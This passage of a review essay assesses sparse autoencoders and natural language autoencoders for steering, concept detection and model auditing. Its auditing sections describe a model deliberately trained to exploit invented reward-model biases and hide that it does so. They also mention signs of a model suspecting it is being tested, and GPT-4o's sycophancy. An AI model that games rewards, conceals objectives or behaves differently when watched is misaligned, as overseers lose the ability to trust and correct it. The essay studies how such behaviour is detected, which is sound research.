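Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. SAEs were not competitive with either. They also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The concepts came from the labels of *Gemma Scope* latents, so the dictionary had a latent with a matching label for each. The other methods learned each concept from 144 examples written by a language model, at a cost of less than one cent per concept.

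In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that these results were unfair to SAEs because the automated labels often pointed to the wrong latent. They instead matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept only latents that measurably affected the output, used at most the 50 best matches at a time, and tuned the steering strength for each. Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting. They add that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a fair point about the science, but users will still prompt for the output they want.

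The comparison with LoRA probably favors the SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen scored them on concepts for which they had already found a good latent, while the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' tests. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen show that a dictionary can contain latents that steer well, and that finding them involves discarding nearly all the others.

### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

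Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. All had about 16,000 latents, so a higher average interpretability score should roughly mean a higher count of interpretable latents. They compared each SAE's average interpretability score with its average steering score on the *AxBench* scale.

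The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. This correlation is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and −0.22 among those with an L0 of about 520, but each group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be due to chance.

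Wang and colleagues then selected latents by their effects instead of their labels. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. The table compares the latents that produced the largest changes with the full sample and with latents chosen by an earlier method, which also selects them by their effect on the output.

| Latents used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
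|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by the earlier method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The highest possible score is 2, so a method that gave perfect answers 7% of the time and scored zero on the rest would average about 0.14. A typical latent is therefore of little use for steering. Selecting latents at least doubled the score, but the researchers kept whichever group of latents steered best for each SAE, which probably inflates the result.

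After selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, for the latents that steer best. Their evidence does not quite show this, because they correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from selection rather than its final score. Suppose selection raises a less interpretable SAE from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The second gains less, 100% against 200%, but steers better. The weak correlation of 0.298 before selection does not have this problem.

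### When standard scores and task scores disagree

*SAEBench* extends the comparison beyond steering by applying eight measures to more than 200 SAEs, which have about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0s from 20 to 1,000.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written label predicts a latent's activity |
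| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents detect a known concept |
| Absorption | How often a general latent misses cases that other latents have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on, say, gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves the detection of other concepts intact |
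| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of hazardous biology and little else |

Researchers had mostly judged new designs by reconstruction at a given L0. Matryoshka SAEs did worse than TopK and BatchTopK by that standard, but they did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. A team that judged designs by reconstruction would therefore have rejected them.

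Larger dictionaries produced a similar conflict. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved with size for every design. But absorption also rose, and for most designs, removing a fixed number of latents became less effective at stopping a classifier from relying on the wrong property. A feature count would not have shown this decline. If the share of latents with passing labels rose from 80% to 85% while the dictionary grew 16-fold, the count would rise 17-fold, even as it became harder to isolate a concept in a few latents.

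However, tests that resemble tasks can still be unreliable. The five tests that Matryoshka SAEs won include targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, both of which Chanin advises against using. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 50 or more latents, better dictionaries tended to score worse. Chanin also found that the average rank correlation between the measures was 0.44 for a set of very different SAEs but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. A team choosing between similar dictionaries could therefore get very different rankings depending on which test it ran.

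The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit was a form of sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Even with this measure, the conclusion depends on the baseline. *SAEBench* found that SAE latents detected concepts significantly better than the same number of individual dimensions of the residual stream. This shows latents are better single units than raw dimensions, but a practitioner would use a classifier trained on all the dimensions together, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

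### Looking for something nobody has named

Detection and steering both start with a concept that someone has already named, which gives the rival methods an advantage. People can collect examples of the concept and train a classifier for it, or write it into a prompt. An SAE has to be useful for that concept without having been trained for it specifically. If nobody knows what to look for, there are no examples to train a classifier on, but a person can still read the labels of the most active latents and notice something unexpected. If this argument is right, SAEs are better suited to discovery than to detection.

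Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples in their own datasets. One was CoLA, an established collection of sentences that people had labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and when the researchers read those sentences, the latent often seemed to be right. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the original label for 25% of them. On mislabeled sentences, this latent was considerably more accurate than a classifier trained on the activations.

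The other dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human-written ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about how people write.

In both cases, though, the researchers later used logistic regression to find the same problem. For the ChatGPT texts, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They suggest that SAEs are still easier to inspect, because the labels already exist, and that a dictionary separates clues that a classifier mixes together. These advantages are useful, but neither example shows a discovery that only an SAE could have made.

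### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can measure discovery with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a secret objective and auditors try to find it. Marks and colleagues built the best-known example in 2025. They wrote documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. One of these invented biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained a language model to exploit most of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours, not only the behaviours themselves.

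SAEs have helped to win this game. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which an AI agent with an SAE found the hidden objective. The agent succeeded when the SAE had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed when those documents were missing. The SAE may therefore have been an elaborate way to search the training data. This is still a practical success, because a company auditing its own model normally has that data. But the SAE should then be compared with ordinary text search, and in later runs, agents that could search the pretraining data often found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

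### Explanations without a dictionary

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first reads an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the finished NLAs explain 60–80% of the variation in the activations. An NLA has no dictionary, so it has no dictionary size $m$ or count $C$, and an improvement to it can't be reported as a larger number of features.

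Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates the natural language autoencoder (NLA) partly by the auditing game. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective. This time the researchers trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on general text, without the invented documents. Agents with no access to the audited model's training data found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools.

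The SAE did not reliably improve the success rate in any version of the game. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Adding fifty accurate latents of the same kind would have raised the feature count without helping the auditor find the answer.

These results have other limits besides the failure rate of at least 85%. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held traces of the Oxford documents. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, and they gave no benefit to agents that could search the pretraining data alone. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The team had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. The change seems reasonable,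 but it favours tools like NLAs.

A case outside the game is in some ways more convincing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had a question translated into English but an answer left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

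### A useful tool that is often wrong

The same explanations contain many false statements. For example, an NLA describing a passage on Korean history may name a source that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gives the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA as 64% for statements about a text's theme, 28% for statements about particular people or things, and 24% for finer details. Anyone can check these statements against the text. Statements about the model's reasoning may be just as unreliable and are much harder to check. The NLA could also make its own inferences from an activation and report them as the model's.

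Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA explanations for themes, give more weight to points that recur across several tokens, and confirm them by other methods. When Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's wrong answer of 492 and reported 491, the NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the sum in advance. An attribution graph supported this, since it contained one latent for numbers ending in 91 and another for numbers ending in 92. The SAE-style latents were useful here for checking an idea that came from the NLA.

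NLAs are also limited by how much compute they need. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens or for monitoring a model throughout training.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested whether good reconstruction guarantees sensible explanations. Before the main training, an NLA learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The researchers prepared one NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B this way and another with deliberately false guesses from Claude. After the main training, the first explained 70% of the variation and the second 68%. But only 7.6% of the first NLA's statements were plausible, down from 21% before the main training, and only 0.7% of the second's were.

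One possible reason is that the explanations usually quote the last token correctly, and that part seems to carry most of the information needed for reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and little data, and the Opus 4.6 NLA is far more accurate. Even so, explained variance is no better a test of understanding for an NLA than for an SAE.

A tool like this can help an auditor even if its leads are only sometimes right, as long as they are easy to check. Success in the auditing game is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model, but it does not show that any particular explanation is true.

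### Whether usefulness is the right standard

Late in 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that interpretability researchers should be more pragmatic: they should work on problems that matter for making AI safe, test their progress on tasks with checkable results, and try the simplest method first. Their argument is based on how hard it is to know whether one has understood a model. A dictionary can look better by every internal measure and still perform worse than logistic regression, and researchers would only find this out by testing both on a task. Good uses for SAEs should also have been easier to find if SAEs had found the units in which models really work.

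A few months earlier, Potts (2025) had defended a different view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts compares AI without scientific theories to epidemiology without genetics, and argues that deep theories eventually lead to new techniques and products. Potts cites number theory, which had no obvious use before modern encryption, and neural networks, which many researchers once dismissed as a dead end. These examples show that early uselessness is weak evidence against a field. But Potts chose them with hindsight, and a list of fields that never found a use would be longer and less familiar.

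Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, concedes to the other side that he has no success story to point to in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals. Potts recommends both deeper theory and more concrete successes, so the two sides disagree mainly about how long to wait for them.

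Another question is whether today's tasks resemble the ones that will matter. Tasks with known answers favour methods that learn from labelled examples, but some of the most important questions have no known answers. For example, Anthropic's researchers want to know whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. They have no way to observe this, so they can't use a benchmark with an answer key. Instead, they checked whether the NLA's signs of suspicion changed as expected. The signs were more common in tests than in real use, and they tended to become rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

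Basic research can also be tested without an application. Peng and colleagues' theory predicted that general latents lost to splitting would return in larger dictionaries, and that prediction could have been false. A researcher who defends SAEs as basic science can point to results like that one, but dictionary size doesn't qualify because the researcher chose it before training.
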